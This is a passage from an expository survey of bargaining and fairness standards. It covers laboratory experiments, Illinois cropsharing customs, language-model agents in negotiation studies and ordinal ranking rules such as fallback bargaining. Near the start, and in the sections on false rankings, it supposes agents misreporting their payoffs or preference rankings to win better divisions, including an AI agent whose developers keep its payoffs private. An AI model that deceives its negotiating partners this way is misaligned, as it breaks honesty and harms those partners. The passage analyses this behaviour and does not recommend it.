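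Agents that agree on a standard must still agree on the payoffs to put into it. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff rate *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is √*t*, so the candidate wants a higher rate. The Nash standard gives a rate of 1/3. If the candidate claims that its payoff is *t*, the rate rises to 1/2. An agent whose developers keep its payoffs private may have a similar reason to misreport them.

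### What people choose when standards conflict

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, tested which agreements people reach when the most equal contract is not the one with the highest total earnings. They had 112 participants bargain in pairs over 22 short lists of contracts, changing partners between rounds. Each pair had two minutes to chat and make proposals. A contract became binding when both partners clicked on it, and if they never agreed on one, neither earned anything.

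In one set of games, the unequal contracts paid 40 to one player and 120 to the other, while the equal contract became steadily less generous. Some pairs could choose between two unequal contracts, one favouring each player, and others had only one:

| Equal contract | Chose it over two unequal contracts | Chose it over one unequal contract |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 95% | 93% |
| 70, 70 | 83% | 91% |
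| 60, 60 | 79% | 64% |
| 50, 50 | 46% | 32% |
| 40, 40 | 4% | 5% |
| 30, 30 | 7% | 0% |

No single standard fits these choices if we assume that people care only about their own money. With two unequal contracts available, the Nash standard selects the equal contract when it pays each player 70, because the product of the payoffs is 4,900 against 4,800, but not when it pays 60, where the product is only 3,600. The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard selects the equal contract down to 50. The share of people choosing the equal contract fell gradually as its payoff fell, which suggests that different people weigh equality and earnings differently. They agreed more clearly on efficiency, since hardly anyone chose an equal contract when another would have made one player better off without making the other worse off.

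People also accepted more inequality when it brought in more money. They could agree on an equal contract that paid each player 50, or on one of two unequal contracts that paid the disfavoured player 40. Equal agreements fell from 71% to 46% when the favoured player's payoff rose from 70 to 120, and to 36% when it rose to 240.

The closest match to Row and Column's problem is a choice between 50 each and a single unequal contract paying 40 and 70. Moving from the equal split to the unequal contract gains one player 20 and loses the other 10, the same ratio as moving from S to B. In this case, 61% of pairs agreed on the equal split, 36% agreed on the unequal contract and 4% reached no agreement. The comparison is rough, because the worse-off player would give up only a fifth of its payoff, whereas Column would give up half.

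When the list contained two unequal contracts, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger amount. They almost always honoured the result, and about 47% of unequal agreements in these games were reached this way. When the list contained only one unequal contract, pairs played it in 1.9% of games. People seem to use a lottery to break a tie between mirror-image plans, but not to settle a dispute between equality and a higher total. The coin toss that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards select for Row and Column may therefore seem less natural to people than either schedule.

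Adding a second unequal contract also tended to make the equal one more popular. When the equal contract paid 50 each, its share rose from 32% to 46%. Galeotti and colleagues attribute this to a compromise effect, in which equality looks like a middle course when each player has a favourite to give up. The effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Nash standard assumes, so it counts against that standard as a description of how people bargain. The evidence is modest, because the average difference across all the games was only just significant and the equal contract's share fell when it paid 70 each.

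Despite these differences, fewer than 6% of all negotiations ended without an agreement. In Romero and Zhang's silent games, players facing similar conflicts coordinated less than half the time. The two experiments differ in many ways, but people who can talk and sign a binding contract evidently do not need to start with the same standard of fairness to reach an agreement.

### Standards in language-model agents

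Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which axioms a fairness standard should satisfy. Work since 2021 has moved towards language models, which could in principle have that discussion in words. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) sets up negotiations between an agent that follows an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or libertarianism, and a partner that has either no such framework or a deliberate bias. This tests how a principled agent fares against an unprincipled one, but not how two agents with rival principles would negotiate.

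Agents can also share a standard but apply it to resources instead of payoffs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language-model agents negotiated over resources for projects with different needs. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents requested the same quantity of a resource, and 48.8% of these equal splits came with a worse joint outcome than the agents could have achieved. The paper describes equal division as a shortcut that lets agents avoid finding out what each of them needs. The standards above compare payoffs, so an equal division of truck hours or dock space would satisfy them only by chance.

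A pair's good results may also hide whose standard of fairness prevailed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same trading game. People made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. Similar totals could hide these differences. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom make negotiations break down, but it can be exploited in the same way as the flexible agents in the 2021 experiments.

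Other researchers build the standard into a system that proposes a division to everyone. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) does this with the Nash standard. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably make agents bargain fairly, citing evidence that agents rewarded for their own payoffs reached lopsided deals. It therefore favours enforcing fairness constraints when the system produces its proposals. A single proposer applies only one standard, but the haulier and the warehouse would still have to agree to use it.

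## When does a norm override bargaining power?

Under the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards, an agent with a better fallback gets a larger share. People often follow a simpler norm, such as dividing money equally, and don't use all their bargaining power. A norm is a shared rule about which outcome is acceptable and how to treat departures from it. It can bring two agents to the same plan even when one could have held out for more.

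### What power predicts

Suppose that coordinating deliveries is worth 100 in total to the haulier and the warehouse, and they have to divide this sum. Without a deal, the haulier could earn 40 from other customers and the warehouse could earn 10. If the haulier's share is *x*, the product of their gains is

(*x* − 40)(100 − *x* − 10) = (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*)

The product of the two gains is zero when the haulier gets 40 or 90, and it peaks halfway between them. The Nash standard therefore gives the haulier 65 and the warehouse 35, so each gains 25 over its fallback.

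If the haulier's fallback is *d*₁ and the warehouse's is *d*₂, the haulier's share is ½(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂). Its share rises by half a unit for each extra unit of its own fallback and falls by half a unit for each extra unit of the warehouse's. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards give the same division here. The utilitarian standard doesn't determine a division, because every full division adds up to 100.

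An equal split gives each company 50, regardless of their fallbacks. With fallbacks of 40 for the haulier and 10 for the warehouse, both still do better than with no deal, although the haulier gains only 10 and the warehouse gains 40. If the haulier's fallback were 60, an equal split would leave it worse off than no deal, whereas the Nash standard would give it 75.

### How much of their power people use

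Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, measure how strongly people respond to fallbacks by estimating how much a person's share rises with their own fallback and how much it falls with their partner's, then adding the two. The sum is 1 if people respond as fully as theory predicts and 0 if they ignore fallbacks. Risk aversion is unlikely to explain a sum below 1, because the usual models of it also predict 1 or more.

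People bargained in one of two ways. In the demand game, each person named an amount without seeing the other's. If the two amounts added up to no more than the total, both got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got their fallbacks. In open bargaining, a pair could exchange offers until time ran out.

In a 2013 experiment by the same researchers, a computer drew the fallbacks at random between 5% and 45% of the total, so both people always did better with an equal split than with no deal. Scores were about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 in open bargaining.

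People may hesitate to exploit an advantage that they got by luck. In the 2017 paper, 176 participants therefore earned their fallbacks by converting letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word, before dividing £10. One person in each pair had shorter words and so usually earned more. In about a quarter of pairs, one person's fallback came to more than half of the £10. The table gives the scores among pairs that reached agreement in the 2017 experiment, with the approximate 2013 scores for comparison:

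| Fallbacks | Would an equal split beat no deal for both? | Demand game | Open bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (2013) | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Earned (2017) | Yes | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Earned (2017) | No | 0.72 | 0.87 |

If people with equal fallbacks would split equally, then with fallbacks of 40 and 10, a score of 0.25 means a division of about 54 to 46, and a score of 0.68 means about 60 to 40. Both are well short of 65 to 35.

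People responded much more fully to differences in bargaining power when an equal split would have left one of them worse off than no deal. Their response in open bargaining scored 0.87 in these cases, statistically indistinguishable from a full response of 1. When an equal split was better than no deal for both people, it made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in open bargaining. When it wasn't, those shares fell to 5% and 8%. The person with the better no-deal payoff would often accept a small gain to split equally, but rarely a loss.

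The equal split probably has more influence in the demand game than in open bargaining because mismatched demands are harder to avoid. A player with a strong fallback can't tell how much extra the other will concede because of it, and half is the easiest demand to predict. In open bargaining, that player can ask for more and retreat if the other refuses. This suggests that the equal split works partly as a focal point, but Anbarci and Feltovich leave open how much of its influence comes from a preference for fairness.

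Earning the fallback made little apparent difference, though the 2013 and 2017 experiments also differed in other ways. Feltovich later compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly in a working paper and found that people responded slightly more to earned ones. In a 1985 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, people exploited a strong position only if they had won it in a game of skill and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable. The instructions had a larger effect than winning the game.

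Social pressure can lead people to accept an equal split even when they would get more without a deal. In an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, some people agreed to split the money equally when they could have had about 80% of it by refusing to deal. They bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, so they may have been reluctant to look greedy.

### When people can commit first

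An agent can also gain power by committing first. If it can bind itself to refuse anything less than a large share, its partner must accept what is left or go without a deal. In a laboratory in Jena, Germany, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested whether people would use this power in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. Their 288 participants played 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new partner in each. The proposer offered a division, and the responder set the minimum they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

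In the basic version, the proposer does not see the responder's minimum before making an offer. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so in theory the proposer takes almost everything. In the second version, the responder first announces a binding minimum. In theory, the responder now sets it at €10, which leaves the proposer with the €2 they could get anyway.

Responders who could commit chose €6 most often, and none chose €10. Proposers in the basic version were greedier, offering about 40% of the money on average. Seven of them asked for €10 or more for themselves, a total of 39 times.

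In the third version, both people committed at the same time. The proposer had nothing to gain from committing, since they could wait to see the responder's demand and then offer that amount. But by the final rounds, almost everyone in both roles committed to €5 or €6. An equal split also ignores the proposer's €2 fallback, whereas the Nash standard would account for it by giving the proposer €7 and the responder €5.

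Being able to commit raised responders' earnings by about €1.24 per round compared with the basic version, bringing them roughly level with proposers' earnings. By the last round, pairs were also 21 percentage points more likely to agree than in the basic version if only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely if both could.

A responder might choose €6 out of caution rather than fairness. A proposer who faces a demand for €10 loses nothing by refusing, and one who faces a demand for €9 loses only €1, so a greedy commitment could easily end in no deal. Chlaß and Miettinen note that a model in which people make mistakes more often when they lose less money by them can explain the responders' restraint when they alone can commit, but not why proposers also committed to an equal split. A simple dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't explain the equal split either, because proposers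 in the basic version had much the same incentives and asked for more. The researchers suggest that people reward partners who leave them good options, or care about whether both sides have similar freedom to choose.

### Half the crop

Norms also shape contracts worth much more than a few euros. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) studies 935 cropsharing contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farms. In these contracts, a landlord lets a tenant farm the land in return for a share of the crop. The two sides can agree on any share, and economic theory predicts that it will vary with the quality of the land and labour. But of the 919 contracts the paper tabulates, 757 gave the tenant half of the corn, 89 gave two-thirds, 62 gave three-fifths and only 11 used any other share.

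The shares clustered by region. In the north of the state, where the soil is better on average, nearly all tenants got half. In the south, most got two-thirds or three-fifths. It makes economic sense that southern tenants got more, because a tenant needs a larger share of a poorer crop to earn the same amount. But within a county, the best farms could be nearly twice as productive as the worst, and in the north tenants on both still got the same share.

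The custom of giving tenants half the crop benefits those on good land. Suppose the same work produces a crop worth $100 an acre on one farm and $60 on another. Under the custom, the tenants earn $50 and $30 an acre. If $30 is enough to attract a tenant, the landlord of the better farm could offer 30% of the crop and keep $70. By following the custom, the landlord gives the tenant an extra $20 an acre.

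Young and Burke considered whether something else cancels out this advantage. Tenants on good land didn't appear to pay more of the costs, since 717 of the 757 half-share contracts also split the cost of fertiliser equally, and tenants almost always supplied the machinery. Crops on better land were no larger than soil quality would predict, which suggests that more skilled tenants had not moved there. Wages don't explain the regional difference either. Tenants in the south generally got a larger share than those on similar soil in the north, although wages were lower in the south.

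Such customs also occur in modern, capital-intensive businesses like Illinois farming, where equal shares were even more common than among rice farmers in West Bengal in the 1970s. About 67% of the West Bengal contracts used equal shares.

### Why a custom can last and then change suddenly

To explain this pattern, Young and Burke propose a model in which landlords care about both profit and conformity. Each landlord chooses among the shares that a tenant would accept. In the simplest version, the landlord scores each share as

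(1 − *x*)*s* + *γn*

Here *x* is the tenant's share, *s* is the value of the crop, and *n* is the number of neighbouring farms that use the same share. The conformity parameter *γ* is how much the landlord values matching one neighbour. Occasionally, a landlord and tenant renegotiate, and the landlord chooses a share with probability proportional to exp(*β* × score). Higher-scoring shares are therefore more likely, and a larger *β* means fewer mistakes.

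If *β* is large, the farms spend most of their time in the arrangement that maximises *R* + *γC*, where *R* is the landlords' total income and *C* is the number of neighbouring pairs that use the same share. Conformity can therefore outweigh profit if *γ* is large enough.

Young and Burke apply the model to an imaginary state where each farm has eight neighbours, shares come in steps of ten percentage points and tenants can earn 32 elsewhere. Farms with different soil quality are interspersed. Half of the northern farms have high-quality soil and half have medium, while the southern farms are split between medium and low.

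| Soil | Value of crop | Lowest share a tenant accepts | Tenant's income | Landlord's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 40% | 34 | 51 |
| Medium | 70 | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| Low | 60 | 60% | 36 | 24 |

If landlords care only about profit, they offer the shares in the table. When Young and Burke simulated the model with *γ* at 3, most northern farms settled on 50% and most southern farms on 60%. Raising *γ* to 8 made each region more uniform but did not produce one custom for the whole state. A statewide custom would have to give tenants at least 60%, because tenants on low-quality soil would refuse a smaller share. Such a custom would cost every northern landlord money and improve conformity only along the border between the regions.

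In the model, a custom can persist against bargaining power. Landlords make take-it-or-leave-it offers, so only tenants' outside wages limit their power. A northern landlord with high-quality soil could gain 8.5 by cutting the tenant's share from 50% to 40%. But if all eight neighbours pay 50%, the landlord would lose eight matches, so the cut is worthwhile only if *γ* is below about 1.06. Otherwise the tenant keeps earning 42.5 instead of 34.

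The same example shows how a custom can change abruptly. Suppose the outside wage gradually rises from 32. Shares stay the same up to 35, because half the crop is still enough for every northern tenant. At 36, all the northern tenants on medium-quality soil refuse to work for half, so their landlords have to offer 60%. Landlords with high-quality soil could still pay 50%. But if one of them has six neighbours paying 60% and two paying 50%, moving to 60% gains four matches at a cost of 8.5, which is worthwhile if *γ* is above 2.125. Each landlord who moves gives the next one more reason to follow.

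Young and Burke open their paper with the economist Alfred Marshall's idea that customs stay fixed and then change all at once, like raindrops that hang on a window frame until a violent shake makes them fall together. Their data cover a single year, so they show sharp differences between regions but cannot show whether customs changed suddenly over time. The survey located farms only by county, so the researchers could not estimate how much neighbours influence each other. The model shows that conformity could produce the Illinois pattern, but other causes remain possible.

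The equal split in the laboratory and the half share in the model can both leave a powerful agent with less than it could get, but they tend to fail once one side would do better without a deal.

### Do AI agents follow a norm or fail to notice their power?

An AI agent that accepts an equal split despite having a better fallback than its partner may be following a norm, or it may not have realized that it could get more. The difference matters to the partner because an agent that follows a norm should still accept the equal split when someone points out its advantage, while one that had overlooked the advantage may then demand more.

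In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People who had negotiated over the same house settled on a median price of $230,000, exactly the midpoint. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both sides in 100 negotiations, settled on medians from $225,000 to $228,500.

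The researchers then changed the descriptions to give one side more leverage. A strong seller had plenty of interest in the house and no need to hurry, for example, while a weak buyer had young children and no other house in view. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars when the models also had details of the house and nearby sales:

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
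|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Bargaining power should raise the price when the seller is strong or the buyer is weak, and lower it when the seller is weak or the buyer is strong. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini each reached a single price across all four scenarios, at opposite ends of the range. With o4-mini, a weak seller got nearly $9,000 more than a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's price moved in the right direction, and only when the buyer's position changed.

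Most of these models seem to have fixed on one end of the range and ignored their leverage. They were not following an equal-split norm, which would have led them to the midpoint. However, theory predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size, because the descriptions changed how urgent and attractive a deal was but left both price limits the same. Shah and colleagues also did not test people on these scenarios, and much more capable models have since appeared.

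In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Gemini Pro behaved more like norm followers. In one game, each agent chooses a quantity to buy, and the price rises with the total. An agent with valuation *b* that buys *x* when the total is *X* earns *bx* − *xX*. If two agents with valuations of 15 each play a best response, each buys 5 and earns 25. If each buys 3.75 instead, each earns about 28.1. The agents moved from 5 to 3.75 over five rounds and often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning.

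Yao and colleagues then made one agent's valuation higher than the other's. When the gap was small, the two still chose similar quantities, even though one could have earned more by deviating. When the gap was large, they switched abruptly, and each chose roughly the quantity that was best for itself. The researchers model this as a limit on the profit an agent will give up to match its partner, above which it stops valuing equality altogether. They do not report how large the gap had to be to cause the switch.

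This resembles a norm that agents follow until they would lose too much by doing so, but they may also have been slow to notice that their valuations differed. They did not know each other's valuations, and in their reasoning they usually assumed a partner's valuation was like their own. An agent that wrongly believes the game is symmetric can choose the symmetric quantity without knowingly giving up an advantage. A large gap in valuations makes this mistake easier to detect, so the agents may have switched suddenly partly because they realized their partner's valuation was different.

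The agents' cooperation also depended on future rounds. When a partner bought too much, an agent raised its quantity, then returned to 3.75 after the partner cut back. It began to buy more near the end of the game and played its best response in the last round. The people in Jena met each partner only once but still committed to about half. The prompts may also have influenced the agents. In their example of a cooperative prompt, written for a different game, Yao and colleagues explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised punishing exploitation.

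A test of whether an agent follows a norm could borrow from these experiments by asking the agent, before it bargains, to state both sides' fallbacks and say which side is stronger. If it then asks for more than it otherwise would, it had probably overlooked its power. If it answers correctly and still proposes an equal split, a norm is the more likely explanation, although the agent may also fail to use what it knows. GPT-4, for example, predicted its partner's turn-taking but did not join in. A second test could raise the agent's fallback above half of the total. An agent that still accepts an equal split is either unusually committed to the norm or unaware that its fallback is worth more.

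### Could very different agents settle on the same norm?

People in Illinois can learn the local custom from their neighbours. AI agents from separate developers may have no shared history to learn from, so they will need another way to identify a common norm. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, argues that very different minds could agree on some norms by reasoning about what the others would answer.

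Suppose every member of a population must say whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. They can't communicate, but each knows that the others are trying to do the same. Critch calls the resulting answer the population's Schelling answer. Such questions are about what is good or bad with all else equal, so "stealing is bad" does not mean that stealing is never justified.

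Critch takes the population to include every kind of intelligent civilisation that might plausibly exist, and defines stealing broadly as taking resources without permission in a way that makes control over them less predictable. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There is a short, general reason to call stealing bad. Any group that makes plans needs some stable expectations about who controls what, so groups that discourage stealing are more likely to survive and grow.
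2. It is hard to make an equally simple case that stealing is good, because a group that encouraged it would waste resources on constant defence.
3. Many different minds could notice this asymmetry.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the natural choice for anyone trying to match them.

A large population can make the group's choice easier to predict. If two people have to find each other in Paris without communicating, each may be somewhat unsure about going to the Eiffel Tower. If ten random strangers join the game and everyone wants to be in the largest group, Critch expects most people to become more confident in that choice. That confidence makes them more willing to take part, which gives others more reason to do so.

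An agent could work out which norm others would name and still use its bargaining power instead of following that norm. Critch describes communities where almost everyone would have said that the expected answer was that premarital sex is "bad", although most people there were having it. Critch's reason for following widely recognised norms is that agents that do so are easier to trust and so have more potential partners.

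The argument is also better suited to simple verdicts than to dividing money. Critch uses it to conclude that mutually beneficial trade is good, but the haulier and the warehouse already agree on that. They need to know whether to divide the 100 equally (50 to 50) or give each side an equal gain over its fallback (65 to 35). Both rules are short and easy to defend, so neither has the kind of advantage that "stealing is bad" has over its opposite. Reasoning about what others would say might rule out seizing the other company's trucks, but it would not settle which of the two rules to use.

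The main objection is that the answer depends on which population the agents have in mind. A Parisian commenter on the essay thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. They asked a Gemini model where to meet and got the Eiffel Tower in English but Notre-Dame in French. Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined a civilisation of countless agents that all serve one central intelligence. These agents might constantly take resources from each other because asking permission is wasteful, and never think of stealing as a moral question.

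Critch replies that agents could look for a compromise between populations. Each member of a population would describe the range of minds that it considers general, and the average of these descriptions would define a new population. Repeating the process might lead to a stable result. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would remain the answer, but calls this speculation. Critch doesn't prove that the process stabilizes, or that agents with different starting points would reach the same population.

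For most practical purposes, agents need to predict a much smaller population than all possible civilisations, but they can still choose the wrong one. An agent that learned about cropsharing from the whole Illinois survey would expect tenants to get half, since more than 80% of the contracts gave them that share. It would often propose the wrong contract in the southern county of Effingham, where two-thirds was the most common share.

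## Can a shared ordinal ranking rule secure coordination?

Two companies that cannot predict each other's norms could agree in advance on a rule for choosing between plans. An ordinal ranking rule uses only each agent's ranking of the plans, not how strongly it prefers one to another, so the agents don't need the common unit of payoff that the utilitarian and egalitarian standards require.

Some of these rules use one public ordering of the plans that doesn't depend on the agents' preferences, while others combine the agents' own rankings.

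### A public list of plans

*Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) discusses conventions that designers impose on teams of agents. These agents all have the same payoffs, so they agree on which outcomes are best, but they may have to choose between several equally good ones.

A lexicographic convention orders plans as a dictionary orders words. The designers fix an order of the agents and an order of the actions. If Row comes before Column and B before S, the list runs BB, BS, SB, SS, where the first letter is Row's action. Each agent picks the first combination on the list that is an efficient equilibrium and does its part in it.

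The same procedure works when payoffs differ. In Bach or Stravinsky, it selects BB. Column prefers SS, but its best response is still to follow the list if it expects Row to do so. This holds for any list, because the rule selects only equilibria. If the rule instead selected "both stay silent" in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the list put it first, each suspect would gain by departing from the plan.

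The agents need only rankings to check whether a plan without randomisation is an equilibrium and whether it is efficient. But they must have the same list, the same set of available plans and the same view of which plans pass both checks. If the warehouse knows that repairs will close the dock early in the morning but the haulier does not, the warehouse moves on to SS while the truck arrives for BB.

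Ideally, all this is common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, every agent knows that every other agent knows it, and so on (Vlassis, 2003, *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI*). In practice, it is enough for each agent to be sufficiently confident about what the others will do. Suppose the companies replace a list that starts with SS with one that starts with BB, but the notice may not have arrived. With payoffs of 3 and 2, Row should switch if it is more than 40% sure that Column will, and Column should switch if it is more than 60% sure that Row will.

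A list does not remove the conflict over which plan comes first. Suppose each company drafts a list with its own favourite at the top, and each agent must decide which list to follow. If both follow the haulier's list, the haulier gets 3 and the warehouse gets 2. If both follow the warehouse's list, those payoffs are reversed, and if they follow different lists, both get nothing. This is the same Bach or Stravinsky game, with lists in place of schedules. A trade association that writes one list for hundreds of companies may have no favourite, but its list can still favour one side. Even alphabetical order would put "early" before "late" and favour the hauliers every time.

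### Moving down both rankings

Fallback bargaining uses the agents' own rankings. Each agent starts with a list containing only its favourite plan. If the favourites differ, both agents add their second choices, then their third, and so on, until some plan is on both lists.

Suppose Row ranks three plans *a*, *b*, *c* and Column ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. After one step the lists are {*a*} and {*c*}. After two they are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *b*}, so the rule selects *b*, the first plan to appear on both lists. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026), citing de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), also describes the result as the plan whose worse rank across the two agents is as high as possible.

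Now add two plans, *x* and *y*, that both agents like less than *a*. Row's ranking becomes *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*, *c* and Column's becomes *c*, *b*, *a*, *x*, *y*.

| Plan | Row's rank | Column's rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *x* | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| *y* | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| *b* | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| *c* | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The rule now selects *a*, Row's favourite. Neither agent has changed how it orders *a*, *b* and *c*, and neither would propose *x* or *y*, since both prefer *a* to either. The outcome changes because the rule scores each plan by its place in the agents' rankings, and the extra plans push *b* down Row's ranking.

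Other rules that count places have the same weakness. *Choice via Dual Ownership* also defines a rule that avoids compromise. It considers only the two agents' favourites and selects the one with more plans below it in the two rankings combined. With three plans, *a* and *c* tie at two each. When *x* and *y* are added, *a* has six plans below it and *c* has four, so *a* wins.

### Removing dominated plans

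An obvious repair is to start by removing every plan that both agents like less than some other plan, and then count. This removes *x* and *y*, and the rule selects *b* again. Both agents must do this, since an agent that skips the step will choose *a* while its partner chooses *b*.

The repair also shows how little information the rankings give the rule. If neither agent is indifferent between any two plans, and no remaining plan is better than another for both, the agents disagree about every pair. One agent's ranking is then the reverse of the other's, and fallback bargaining selects the plan in the middle.

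The result therefore depends on how many plans lie on each side. Suppose the haulier always prefers an earlier delivery and the warehouse a later one. If the possible hours are 6, 9 and 12, the rule selects 9. If the haulier persuades the warehouse to list 7 and 8 as well, the rule selects 8. Removing dominated plans does not prevent this, because no hour is better than another for both companies.

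If the number of remaining plans is even, two plans share the middle and the rule ties. Bach or Stravinsky has two efficient plans, B and S, so fallback bargaining returns both and leaves the agents with the same choice they started with. They can break the tie with a shared coin or a public list. A list used only to break ties gives its author less influence than one that decides every case, but in a game with only two plans, the list still decides the outcome.

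### False rankings

An agent may gain by misreporting the order of its preferences, though it cannot gain by exaggerating their strength. Suppose Row really ranks the five lettered plans *a*, *b*, *x*, *y*, *c*, and Column's ranking is still *c*, *b*, *a*, *x*, *y*. If Row reports honestly, the result is *b* after two steps. If Row pretends to prefer *x* and *y* to *b*, the reported rankings are those in the table and Row gets *a*.

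Removing dominated plans prevents this lie from working but allows another. Suppose delivery could be at 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10. If both companies are honest, they settle on 8. But the haulier could report the order 6, 7, 10, 8, 9. Both rankings now place 10 above 8 and 9, so the rule removes 8 and 9. The middle of the remaining three hours is 7, which the haulier truly prefers to 8. Without the removal step, the rule would have selected 10 and the lie would have backfired.

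The warehouse can lie in the same way by reporting 10, 9, 6, 8, 7, which would move the delivery to 9 if the other company ranked honestly. If both companies lie, the rule removes 7, 8 and 9 and leaves a tie between 6 and 10, so they lose the compromise that honest rankings would have given them.

One response is to replace reports with a game in which self-interested moves lead to the compromise. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) studies a negotiation protocol that nearly achieves this. In its subgame-perfect equilibria, where each agent's strategy is a best response at every point in the game, the outcome is almost always the plan that fallback bargaining selects from those both agents prefer to no deal. According to the paper, this version of fallback bargaining is equivalent to Bucklin voting with two voters, an electoral method that also counts first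 choices, then second choices and so on.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes a short game that ends with one agent choosing from a set of alternatives. In problems that the paper calls regular, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a compromise, and each possible compromise results from at least one such equilibrium. With games like this, a mediator doesn't need to trust anyone's report. But each agent has to predict the other's choices to work out the equilibrium, so the agents still need to know each other's rankings.

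### Measuring a team's interest by ranks

A team reasoner asks what the pair should do, so it needs a measure of what is best for the pair. Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, object to using the average payoff because it requires comparing one player's payoffs with the other's and can lead to sacrificing one player entirely. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing, lone defection has the higher average payoff, 2.5 compared with 2.

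Their alternative works in four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes for each player, starting from 0 for the worst. Outcomes that a player likes equally share a rank.
2. Find the highest payoff that each player can guarantee by acting alone. Its rank is that player's threshold.
3. Count how many ranks each outcome lies above each player's threshold.
4. Select the outcome for which the smaller of the two counts is largest.

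They apply it to a game of Chicken, in which each player can insist or give way:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Row's ranks above threshold | Column's ranks above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Row insists | 10, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both give way | 4, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Column insists | 1, 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Both insist | 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The measure selects "both give way", the only outcome that leaves both players above their thresholds. The average would select "only Row insists". However, "both give way" is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to give way does better by insisting. The plan therefore holds only if both players continue to reason as a team. A lexicographic convention would never select "both give way".

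In Bach or Stravinsky, the two efficient plans tie on this measure because each is two ranks above the threshold for one agent and one rank above it for the other. Karpus and Radzvilas report the same tie in a similar game with payoffs of 3 and 2. The symmetric and asymmetric versions have the same rankings, so no rule based only on rankings can distinguish them. Agents that use such a rule avoid the dispute over whether to favor the highest total or equal payoffs, but the rule gives them no reason to choose one plan over the other.

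The measure is also vulnerable to filler plans. If both agents rank no deal last and neither is indifferent between any two plans, the measure picks the same plan as fallback bargaining, because counting up from the bottom of both rankings gives the same result as counting down from the top.

The 2014 paper already includes a variant that accounts for how strongly players prefer one outcome to another. It rescales each player's payoffs so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 100, then measures distance above the threshold in these units. In one example, the first outcome pays the players 5 and 2, the second pays them 4 and 10, and the two tie when measured by ranks. After rescaling, the worse-off player is 10 units above the threshold in the first outcome and 60 in the second, so the variant selects the second.

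By the time the work appeared in a journal, payoffs had replaced ranks altogether. Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, define a player's advantage from an outcome as

(*u* − *r*) / (*m* − *r*)

Here *u* is the player's payoff, *m* is the player's highest possible payoff, and *r* is a reference point. The team selects the outcome that makes the smaller advantage as large as possible, as long as nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone. This rule closely resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. It needs cardinal payoffs but no comparison of payoffs between players, and a filler plan makes no difference unless it changes someone's highest payoff or reference point. The two plans in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky tie if the agents cannot use a lottery, as they do under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

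The new formula introduces a further choice. Karpus and Radzvilas discuss three reference points: the worst payoff in the game, the worst payoff that could result if both players chose best responses to plausible beliefs, and the payoff a player can guarantee alone. In one of their games, the outcomes pay:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays D | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

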